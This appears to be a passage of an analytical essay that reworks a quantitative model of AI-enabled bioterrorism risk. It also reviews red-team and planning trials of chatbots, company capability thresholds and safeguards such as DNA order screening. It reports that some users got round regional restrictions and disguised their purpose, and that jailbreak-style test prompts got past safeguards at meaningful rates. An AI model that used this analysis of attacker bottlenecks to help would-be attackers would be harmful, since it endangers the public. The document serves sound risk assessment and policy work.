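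Automation could change this more than advice does. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. A person using such a laboratory would need less skill and perhaps much less patience. But Turner points out that experts built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its supplies and stepped in after several equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. A loner with a grievance would have to get access to such a laboratory, and the people who run it could notice what he asked it to make.

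## Which factor matters most when the argument is put into numbers?

Many of the estimates of intent, patience and laboratory success in earlier sections come from one model, which Righetti published in 2025 for GovAI, a nonprofit research organization. AI companies test whether their systems know virology, and Righetti built the model to convert those test scores into an estimate of how many more epidemics to expect. It multiplies motive, skill and practical success, so anyone can change one and see how much the result changes.

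### How the model works

The model covers lone actors, here meaning up to five people, who make a virus and release it to cause an epidemic. It has six parameters:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × practical success × intent rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the chance of making a virus about as complex as influenza in good conditions. Practical success, which Righetti calls operational success, is the chance that someone who can do this also handles everything outside the science, including obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

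Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for biology PhDs with laboratory training, for science graduates and for everyone else, counting only people who could afford the project.

The evidence is much better for some parameters than for others. Education and wealth statistics give a fair idea of how many people belong to each group. Records of natural epidemics since 1600 help in estimating the number of deaths, which Righetti puts at about 2.5 million per epidemic.

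Laboratory success is harder to estimate. Righetti relies mainly on forecasters' answers and an earlier assessment by 12 experts, then checks these against error rates in other difficult work. For example, if the job has 14 hard steps and an expert has a 3% chance of making a mistake at each, the same as a surgeon during an operation, the expert has a 65% chance of finishing without a mistake.

Righetti estimates the chance of practical success from more unusual comparisons, plots against US presidents and sophisticated heists. Only two of 32 plots injured the target (6%), while 18 of 23 heists succeeded (78%). Righetti treats these rates as lower and upper limits and chooses values in between. The intent rates come from the comparisons with past plots described earlier.

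Finally, Righetti assumes that one release in five causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. This combines a 40% chance that some known virus could cause such an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%, raising the final risk by a quarter.

### What the model predicts

Righetti puts the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, or about one every 670 years. In the main AI scenario, a system passes two tests. It raises the share of science graduates who can make the virus by ten percentage points in a three-month trial, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory. With such a system and no safeguards, the risk rises to about 1.0% a year, or roughly one epidemic a century, and expected deaths rise from 2,000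 to 14,000 a year.

The trial of mid-2025 models described in the previous section came nowhere near the first threshold, though newer models may be closer.

The 90% intervals are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% today and from 0.15% to 13% with AI. Much of the uncertainty concerns factors that the scenario doesn't change, such as how often a released virus spreads. If Righetti has overestimated that, both figures are too high, but the proportional increase stays the same. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

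### Redoing the calculation

The summary of Righetti's report gives a central value for each parameter, so we can check the result by hand. I calculated the last row, which shows expected releases over 10,000 years to avoid tiny decimals.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, today → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
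| Practical success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million a year, today → with AI | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per 10,000 years, today → with AI | 60 → 121 | 20 → 436 | 7 → 132 |

If 1% of today's 20 million science graduates could make the virus, that is 200,000 people. If 33% of those could also manage the practical side, 66,000 people could do both. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there would be about 0.002 releases a year, or 20 every 10,000 years.

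The three groups together produce 87 releases per 10,000 years today and 688 with AI. One in five releases causes an epidemic, which gives 17 epidemics over the same period today and 138 with AI, or annual chances of about 0.17% and 1.4%.

The published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, are lower because they come from a simulation that picks a value for every parameter from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The figures appear to be the medians of the results, and the median of many products can differ from the product of the central values.

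The median is too low for some purposes, such as estimating the chance of an epidemic next year. The right figure for that is the average, which is higher because a few of the simulated worlds are very dangerous. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, Righetti's intervals imply averages of about 0.35% today and 2.6% with AI. The proportional increase is about the same as for the medians.

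### A mislabeled row

The summary describes the row for practical success as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". Read literally, this description means that two-thirds of the biologists are caught or stopped, compared with one-third of the novices.

The label is backward. The body of the report calls the same parameter a success rate, gives it as 65% for biologists, and applies it to the 33,000 biologists who could make a virus to get 22,000 who could carry out the whole project. Righetti also explains that biologists should do better because they can give more convincing reasons for their work.

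The mistake is easy to miss because today's risk is 0.17% under both readings. With AI, however, taking the label literally gives a risk of 2.4% a year instead of 1.4%. This is because AI mostly helps novices, and the literal reading makes them twice as good at the practical side as the correct one does.

The report is also inconsistent about novices' practical success, which is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed results and 50% in one passage. If the figure is 26%, the risk rises from 0.16% to 1.1%, and if it is 50%, the risk rises from 0.20% to 2.0%. The increase is therefore between sevenfold and tenfold whichever figure Righetti intended.

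### Changing one factor at a time

The same method can show which factor matters most. Each row in the table below changes only what its first column describes. Some totals differ by one from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

| Change | Releases by biologists | Releases by graduates | Releases by everyone else | Total per 10,000 years | Chance of an epidemic each year | Risk compared with today |
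|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 7 | 87 | 0.17% | 1 |
| AI's effect on laboratory skill | 121 | 218 | 66 | 404 | 0.81% | 4.7 times |
| AI's effect on intent | 60 | 40 | 13 | 113 | 0.23% | 1.3 times |
| AI's effect on both | 121 | 436 | 132 | 688 | 1.4% | 7.9 times |
| Nobody fails for practical reasons | 90 | 60 | 20 | 170 | 0.34% | 2.0 times |

AI's effect on skill matters by far the most. If practical success were certain, including never getting caught, the risk would only double, because Righetti already expects two-thirds of the capable biologists and a third of the capable novices to succeed. The scenario sets AI's effect on this factor at zero, because Righetti assumes that AI would help with planning but that the people it newly enables to make a virus would be less able on average than those who already can, and that these effects roughly cancel.

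Skill and intent together multiply the risk by 7.9, more than the 6.1 from multiplying their separate effects, 4.7 and 1.3. The combined effect is larger because AI raises skill most among the same people whose intent it doubles.

As in the toy example, rare motive lowers the total but does not cancel a proportional rise in skill. The risk rises almost eightfold even though the intent rates are no more than one person in three million a year. If the intent rates were all ten times lower, the risk would still rise almost eightfold, from 0.017% to 0.14%.

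Motive still offers some protection in the model. AI increases the number of people who could carry out the project more than ninefold, from about 152,000 to 1.4 million. If intent stays the same, risk rises only 4.7-fold, because most of the newly capable people are novices, who are much less likely to try than biologists. Biologists account for about 70% of the risk today, even though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. With AI, their share of the risk falls to 18%.

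Skill is not always the more important factor. It has the larger effect here because Righetti assumes that AI multiplies novices' skill by 10 or 11 but their intent by only two. If AI made novices 13 times as likely to try but did not improve their skill, the risk would rise by the same factor of 4.7. In Righetti's simulations, intent could also matter a great deal. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate rises, to one per million. Making both changes pushes them above 100,000.

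Some models leave out intent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes a fixed number of attempts a year and varies how long attackers work and how likely they are to succeed. This is simpler, but it excludes the possibility that AI leads more people to try. With Righetti's central values, ignoring that effect would miss about 40% of the risk in the AI scenario.

Severity could matter as much as any of these factors. Righetti describes a second scenario in which AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises further, from 1.05% to only 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because each epidemic is deadlier.

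### What would make AI's help matter less?

If novices never wanted to cause an epidemic and only biologists tried, the risk would be 0.12% a year today and 0.24% with AI. It would still double, because Righetti assumes that AI doubles biologists' success in the laboratory, but it would not rise eightfold. Defenders of the motive view who want to show that AI tutoring is nearly harmless therefore have to argue both that novices almost never have the motive and that AI gives experts little help.

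Correcting the arithmetic slip in the intent rates, discussed earlier, might lower science graduates' rate from 0.03 to about 0.005 per million, a sixth of its original value. If all three groups' rates fell by the same proportion, AI would raise the risk from 0.03% to 0.23%, still an almost eightfold increase. If only the novices' rates fell, AI would raise it from 0.13% to 0.43%, a little over threefold. The correction lowers the estimated risk in both cases, but it reduces AI's relative effect only if it applies to novices and not to experts.

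AI would also raise the risk much less if it could not supply the skill. In the trial of mid-2025 AI models, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied novices' chance of success on a typical laboratory task by 1.4. If we multiply novices' laboratory success in the risk model by 1.4 and keep the biologists' unchanged, the risk rises by only 12%, from 0.17% to 0.19%. This may be too low even for those AI models, because the whole project involves several tasks and the gains could compound. Three successive gains of that size would multiply laboratory success by 2.7 and the total risk by about 1.5, still far below 4.7.

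Righetti may also underestimate how much attackers' lack of persistence weakens the result. The scenario's ten-point gain comes from an imagined trial in which people work for three months. The model adds all ten points to science graduates' overall laboratory success, raising it from 1% to 11%. But Righetti estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in a month's work would last three months. If the others gain nothing from AI, the average gain is 3.2 points instead of ten. Applying the same correction to every group except the biologists lowers the risk with AI from 1.4% to about 0.7%, which is four times today's level.

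That correction could be too large, because people who keep working for a year might gain much more than ten points, and some impatient people might succeed in under three months with good enough help. But the correction suggests that an AI that helps only patient people would be considerably less dangerous than the headline figure implies.

### How much should we trust the inputs?

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says attempts to quantify AI risk are at an early stage, and Righetti acknowledges that the model depends heavily on subjective judgment. To check the model, Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to review a draft and enter their own numbers. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year today (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% a year with AI (interval 0.1% to 3.3%).

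This agreement may partly reflect anchoring, because the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own. The reviewers also disagreed strongly, which the medians don't show. Some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. One wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor", while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than others did. Three declined to raise the intent rate because that seemed too speculative. Taken separately, the subject experts expected AI to triple the risk, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

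For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed the larger group of experts and superforecasters mentioned earlier, who had not seen the model's estimates. On the most similar question, the median answer rose from about 0.3% to about 2%, again roughly sevenfold. Those answers also covered epidemics that start with laboratory accidents, so they should be somewhat higher than the model's estimates. However, Righetti used answers from the same survey to estimate some of the model's inputs, so this is only partly an independent check.

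The choice of experts can affect such results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But the superforecasters among Righetti's reviewers did not think motive was especially rare. Their range for science graduates' intent was about three times as high as Righetti's.

Older attempts to put numbers on terrorism are not encouraging. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, but a single five-year period cannot show whether that estimate was good. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Experience is even less useful for epidemics, because we would have to wait about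 280 years without one to reject an annual risk of 1.05% with 95% confidence.

Terrorists also respond to what other people do, unlike the machines for which engineers developed this kind of risk assessment. If governments made biological attacks harder, some attackers might switch to bombs, and anyone using a model of biological attacks alone would count those attackers as stopped.

If a mistake about the number of people or the chance of an epidemic applies equally to all three groups, it changes the estimated total but not the proportional effect of AI. A mistake about who has the motive, or about how much AI raises skill, changes both. The model is therefore more useful for finding what an argument depends on than for deciding whether the annual risk is 0.2% or 2%.

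### When the factors depend on each other

Righetti raised the estimate of novices' practical success above the rate suggested by ordinary terrorists because someone who has already made a virus is probably determined and capable. One reviewer could not separate the two factors, and another objected that a good scientist may be terrible at keeping a secret.

Motive and skill may also be connected within each group, which a model with one average intent rate per group leaves out. Amodei argues that people with the ability to kill on a mass scale are less likely than average to want to. If novices who can make a virus today are only a tenth as likely to try as others with the same education, the current risk would be about 0.13% instead of 0.17%. But AI would give the skill to people without this restraint, so its effect on skill alone would multiply the risk by about 6 instead of 4.7.

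Righetti assumes that biologists and novices are equally persistent, but biologists might keep going longer because they expect to succeed. AI could give novices the same confidence, and its effects on skill, intent and persistence would then reinforce one another.

### The missing groups

The model leaves out organized groups, so we can't use it to judge whether group competence is the bottleneck. It excludes Aum Shinrikyo because more than five people worked on the group's weapons. Righetti concentrates on lone actors partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances.

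A rough calculation suggests that omitting groups could be important. Aum is the one strong case since 1970 of a group that might have sought a pandemic virus, so we assume that one such group appears every 50 years. An assessment that Righetti cites puts a somewhat capable group's chance of making such a virus at 40% to 50%. If we use 45%, assume that half of these groups fail for practical reasons, and keep the one-in-five chance of an epidemic, groups add about 0.09 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, roughly half as much as all the lone actors in the model. Aum's record makes 45% look too high, but better advice from AI might make it more realistic.

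The model also leaves out governments, anthrax and chemical weapons, and it counts a virus that kills 9,000 people as a failure. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI with these abilities. *Dark Speculation* points out more generally that it is hard to anticipate every plausible route to an extreme outcome. Adding routes would make the total more complete, but each would need its own guesses about motive, skill and organization.

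### A comparison with cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risk. Their models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Righetti's model has no separate factor for the number of attempts, and in effect each attacker makes one a year.

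In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. No factor was consistently the most important. Sometimes AI increased the damage mainly by attracting more attackers, and sometimes by making attacks more successful or more harmful. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because attacking more often increases the risk of getting caught.

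Murray and colleagues attribute shares of an increase to each factor by comparing the logarithms of how much each one grew. This method attributes about 81% of the increase in Righetti's AI scenario to skill and about 19% to intent, after averaging over which of the two changes first. Skill therefore accounts for a much larger share in Righetti's model than any single factor does across the cyber models. The two crimes may really differ, since a novice can already buy or copy much of what a simple cyberattack requires, but the gap could also result from Righetti's guess that intent only doubles.

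The cyber results also have weaknesses. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware model, the AI's estimates of probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The finding that no factor dominates could therefore partly reflect low AI estimates of how many more people would attack. The human estimates were not perfectly reliable either, as one expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower than it.

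Anterola and colleagues point out that cyber experts can consult decades of incident records, whereas experts on biological attacks have to reason about attacks that have never happened. This advantage is limited because many victims keep quiet and attackers rarely publicize their failures.

Murray and colleagues also describe a problem that is especially serious for epidemics. If nobody carries out a certain kind of attack today, the starting number of attackers and attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of AI help still gives zero, so the modeler has to make up a starting number. Righetti avoids the zero by borrowing intent rates from other kinds of violence, so the accuracy of the model's total risk estimate depends on how comparable those kinds of violence are.

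## What should AI tests and safeguards target under each view?

Righetti's model needs numbers for motive, skill and practical success, but AI companies mostly test skill. According to Transformer, most of their biological risk evaluations measure how well an AI model can guide someone in designing and producing a pathogen in a laboratory. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, thinks people understand "the operational side of bioweapon development" less well. This gap matters much more if attackers mostly fail at planning than if they mostly fail in the laboratory.

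### What each view would have companies test

| If the main limit is | Users who matter most | AI help that would matter most | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Aggrieved or desperate people, including some with scientific training | Encouraging violent ideas, or making a weapon look easy | How chatbots respond to violent talk over weeks, and how many users seriously try |
| Group competence | Existing groups, and individuals who would otherwise need one | Planning, coordination, spotting mistakes, replacing members | Whether people with AI finish a long project and notice when it is failing |
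| Detection | Plotters who would otherwise need accomplices | Doing work that a possible informant would have done | The share of simulated plots that monitoring finds, how early, and with how many false alarms |
| Technical steps | People with the motive but little relevant science | Teaching, troubleshooting and automating laboratory work | Success in real laboratory work, with and without AI |

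Companies already do at least part of what the bottom row describes. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices is the best example, though most tests are cheaper and are run entirely on computers.

A chatbot's effect on motive is the hardest to test. Researchers can have simulated users talk about violence and see whether the chatbot encourages them. But would-be attackers are so rare that even a large experiment could miss an effect on them, so companies would also have to study what real users do.

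Researchers could test group competence without involving a weapon by asking teams to run a difficult but harmless scientific project over several months, and arranging for an early result to show that the plan isn't working. Aum's leaders ignored a result like that. If teams with AI noticed the problem and changed course more often than teams without it, that would be evidence that AI supplies some of the judgment that badly run groups lack.

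For detection, companies could have testers pose as plotters and count how many their monitoring catches, which a total of police referrals cannot show.

A factor that AI can't change needs no AI test, even if it is the main limit on attacks. For example, if prison sentences deter most would-be attackers and AI doesn't change that, we would learn nothing more about it by testing chatbots.

### Where the views agree

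A trained virologist who wants to cause an epidemic but can't organize a long project is a concern whether the main limit is motive or technical skill. This person already has the skill and is one of the few with the motive. AI can fairly easily supply the missing planning, and better planning might also mean fewer mistakes that alert the police.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than novices. A disgruntled virology postdoc with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to do harm. Tests that use only novices will not measure the greater risk from trained people who use AI.

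There may be very few such people, though. In Righetti's model, perfect planning help for capable biologists would increase total releases by only about a third, much less than giving novices laboratory skill would. Planning help could matter more for organized groups, which the model doesn't include.

### The RAND planning exercise

In the best-known test of planning, RAND had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers and write plans for a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). A typical team had a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone used to working with chatbots. The test used AI models from the summer of 2023, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

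The attackers in the four scenarios were a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group seeking attention for its cause, a faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company preparing the way for an invasion. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams each had a different chatbot as well. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

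Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean (the square root of their product) because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scored 5 on one and 1 on the other got 2.2 overall, while one that scored 3 on both got 3.

| Average score | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
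|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Overall viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 overall and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a difference of about one point or more. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

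The largest gain was in operational feasibility, where teams using chatbot A scored 0.88 points higher than teams with only the internet. This is weak evidence that AI helps more with planning than with biology. The p-value was 0.14, and the table contains four such comparisons. If the chatbots had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value this low about 45% of the time. The chat logs also didn't clearly show that the better plans came from the chatbot.

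The people on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Both had a chatbot, and they came last and third from last among all 15 teams. A third added team, whose members knew chatbots well but had no background in biology or operations, scored highest, at 5.24. It seems to have succeeded mainly by reading published research carefully.

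That top score is a little too high. Fewer experts marked the plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With the same deduction, it would have scored about 4.7, below the best ordinary team's 5.11. Still, three diligent people with no relevant background did better than most of the teams that had a biologist.

The exercise tested only part of what an attack requires. RAND gave the teams their motive, recruited the members and set the deadline. Nobody had to work in a laboratory, hide from the police or worry that a colleague would inform on them. Chatbot A also refused many detailed questions, so the results of the teams using it partly reflect 2023 safeguards rather than the model's capabilities.

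### Planning tests since 2024

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes a later trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for obtaining a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had removed the safeguards from both models.

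Better models are only one possible reason that Anthropic's result differs so much from RAND's. Anthropic's participants faced no refusals, and they had two days instead of seven weeks. The shorter time may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because people with only the internet had little time to read the research that helped RAND's top team.

All the participants who used Opus 4 still made critical errors, so their plans would have failed as written. A score of 63% therefore does not mean a 63% chance of success, and it would be a mistake to use 2.5 as the factor by which technical success increases in the toy example.

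Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It gives its best models the stronger safeguards anyway, so it saves these expensive trials for weaker models, where it needs to decide whether those safeguards are necessary. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means the public learns least about how much planning help the best models can give.

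Some newer evidence comes from *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the system card (a company's account of how it tested a model) that Anthropic published in June 2026. In one tabletop study, teams of general biologists using Claude Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists. If that holds outside a tabletop exercise, a group might not need to recruit specialists, which would make the group easier to run and hide.

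Tests of whether AI helps with ordinary terrorism are less developed, and the counterterrorism organization Tech Against Terrorism announced a dedicated benchmark only in July 2026. *Closing the Gap* (Heath 2026) mentions two academic exercises in which safeguards failed at meaningful rates, one with 2,250 requests to five AI platforms and the other with 3,840 test prompts. These exercises measured how often chatbots answered requests they should refuse, but not whether the answers would make an attack more likely to succeed. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who had only the internet.

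### Whom do AI companies imagine?

A test is useful only if the people in it resemble real attackers. Transformer reported that in early 2026 Anthropic admitted it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because governments restrict access to the relevant information. In the Risk Report, Anthropic adds that it is unsure how skilled attackers are and that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

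Anthropic's main threat model concerns individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic expects the work to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or longer, so it concentrates on preventing sustained help. This is consistent with Righetti's estimate that people who keep going for at least six months account for most successes. Anthropic acknowledges that its expectations may be wrong, in which case its safeguards would reduce the risk less reliably.

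The company also considers bottlenecks when deciding which weapons to study. It puts less emphasis on nuclear and radiological weapons because a lack of materials limits attackers more than a lack of knowledge does. It gives chemical weapons a lower priority than pandemics because an attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the police more chances to intervene.

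Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, each based on a different kind of attacker. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, unofficial notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* describes the attacker as a well-resourced team that would use AI in place of extremely specialized expertise.

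In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and says the limiting factor for novel weapons is rare expert talent. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic was less confident about CB-2 than in earlier cards, and wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic also found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. Treating a model as having reached CB-1 is therefore partly a precaution.

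Both thresholds apply to attackers who already have a motive. CB-1 describes attackers without scientific training, and CB-2 describes funded teams without rare experts. Neither describes people who have the scientific skills but can't work together or finish a project. The word "deploy" in CB-1 is broad enough to include operational help, though, so Anthropic could test how much its models help with planning more thoroughly without changing the threshold.

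The evidence behind CB-2 already goes beyond laboratory knowledge. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model fell short in strategic judgment, in producing expert-level ideas and in giving well-calibrated technical advice. Strategic judgment is part of what a good leader provides, so improvement there would also matter to people who think organization is the main limit.

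The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test. Under Anthropic's wording in the Mythos 5.1 card, a model must functionally replace rare experts to reach CB-2. A model that made a team of experts twice as fast but could not replace them might fall short.

Heath finds that none of the main risk frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has a separate category for terrorism. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists as a distinct kind of attacker, but only in connection with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. All three companies ban terrorist use, and OpenAI and Anthropic test for extremist content. Heath, who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company that works on AI evaluations, wants regular exercises devoted to terrorism.

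A separate category would help only if it led to different tests. If companies used it to count more refusals, they would still know little about whether AI helps a group plan. Juelich recommends concentrating on what the Washington Examiner calls the "operational middle ground", the routine problems that AI already helps extremist groups solve.

### Who turns up in practice

Companies can also learn about attackers from the people they catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips reported for CNN that it includes five biological cases, in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Over 30 days, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts that might be concerning.

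These users do not look much like the novice in most threat models. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before publication, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". At Righetti's rates, a population of about 220 million would produce only two or three serious lone would-be attackers a year. Most of the 35 efforts are therefore more likely to be research, legitimate or not, than the work of lone actors planning an epidemic.

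The cases in Anthropic's report are not a fair sample of attackers. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and questions about advanced research are easier to recognize as dangerous. A lone novice might ask about basic laboratory methods, as thousands of students do. The report is therefore poor evidence that unskilled people don't misuse AI, though it is good evidence that skilled people do.

Views about motive also affect how serious a lapse in safeguards looks. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often poorly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If would-be attackers appeared among these contractors at the same rate as among Righetti's science graduates, there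 would be one about every 670 years. They would appear more often if people with bad intentions had sought out the work. A lapse affecting hundreds of millions of ordinary users would be far more dangerous.

### Is biology getting too much attention?

An opinion article in Breaking Defense compares the fear of AI-made plagues to worrying so much about an asteroid that you fall into an open manhole. Terrorism scholars who doubt that AI will transform the threat similarly argue that money and officials' attention are limited, and that cyberattacks by hostile states and criminal gangs may deserve more of both.

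They also have a good historical example. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might use computers as a "weapon of mass disruption". Researchers still cannot confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization, although terrorists have since killed people with knives and vehicles.

But one false alarm doesn't show that the next will be false, and an unlikely attack can still deserve attention if it would kill enough people. The average epidemic in Righetti's model kills about 2.5 million people. If the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year, about 15 times the toll of the Oklahoma City bombing. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 25 deaths a year. The disagreement over priorities therefore depends largely on a probability that nobody can measure directly.

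Amodei thinks the possible death toll is too high to rely on a lack of motive to prevent attacks. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers, which he says make up nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors will omit them to save money, and wants governments to start with transparency rules and move to stricter laws as the evidence becomes clearer.

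The argument about limited attention is weaker against AI companies' spending on safeguards than against government spending, because if Anthropic turned off its classifiers, the savings would not go to the police. But a counterterrorism official who spends a year on AI and pandemics has less time to work on preventing bombings.

David Manheim told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agrees that money would do the most good if spent on basic gaps in biosecurity. Someone can hold this view and still think AI is dangerous, since a measure that stops an attack will usually work whether or not the attacker had a chatbot.

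### Measures worth having on either view

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the clearest example. It can stop both a novice taught by AI and an expert who never needed AI. It might also expose a plot early or discourage someone from starting one. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled a test order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. In early 2026 no US law required companies to screen, though two senators had introduced a bill that would, according to Transformer. Amodei supports mandatory screening as an addition to AI safeguards, not a replacement for them.

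Better disease surveillance, faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air would reduce deaths from natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones, so they are worth paying for even if nobody ever attempts an attack. Amodei expects less from them than from prevention because a disease spreads by itself, while a government has to organize the response. Preparation can only partly solve that problem. The United States has moved away from such preparation, laying off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff in 2025.

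Measures such as screening are useful however dangerous AI is, but they are more useful if it is more dangerous. In Righetti's model, stopping half of all releases would lower the yearly risk of an epidemic by about 0.09 percentage points today and 0.7 points with AI. People who disagree about the danger from AI can therefore agree that screening should exist, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it.

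Restrictions on AI itself are harder to judge. According to Transformer, Manheim suggested that companies leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of their training data. This would make the models much harder to misuse, but also less useful for some research. That loss seems easier to justify if many people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack than if hardly anyone does.

Limiting access to vetted users hinders researchers less, and Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.1. But if vetting mostly confirms that someone is a real scientist with a real employer, it depends on such people rarely wanting to kill. Nearly all of them probably don't, but this vetting would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

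Sharing information about attackers is useful whichever factor limits attacks most, because it could show which factor that is. Intelligence agencies know about plots that never became public, and AI companies know what users ask. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed an AI threat fusion center to combine this knowledge, according to the Washington Examiner. An article in War on the Rocks also argues for giving AI developers more national-security intelligence.

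Agencies could help AI companies most by sharing what stopped failed plots. If most serious plotters gave up because the science was too difficult, companies would have good reason to keep concentrating on laboratory help. If most quarreled, lost interest or told a friend, companies should spend more of their effort on planning and monitoring. Agencies could release a simple count, without names or technical details, and reveal little that is secret.
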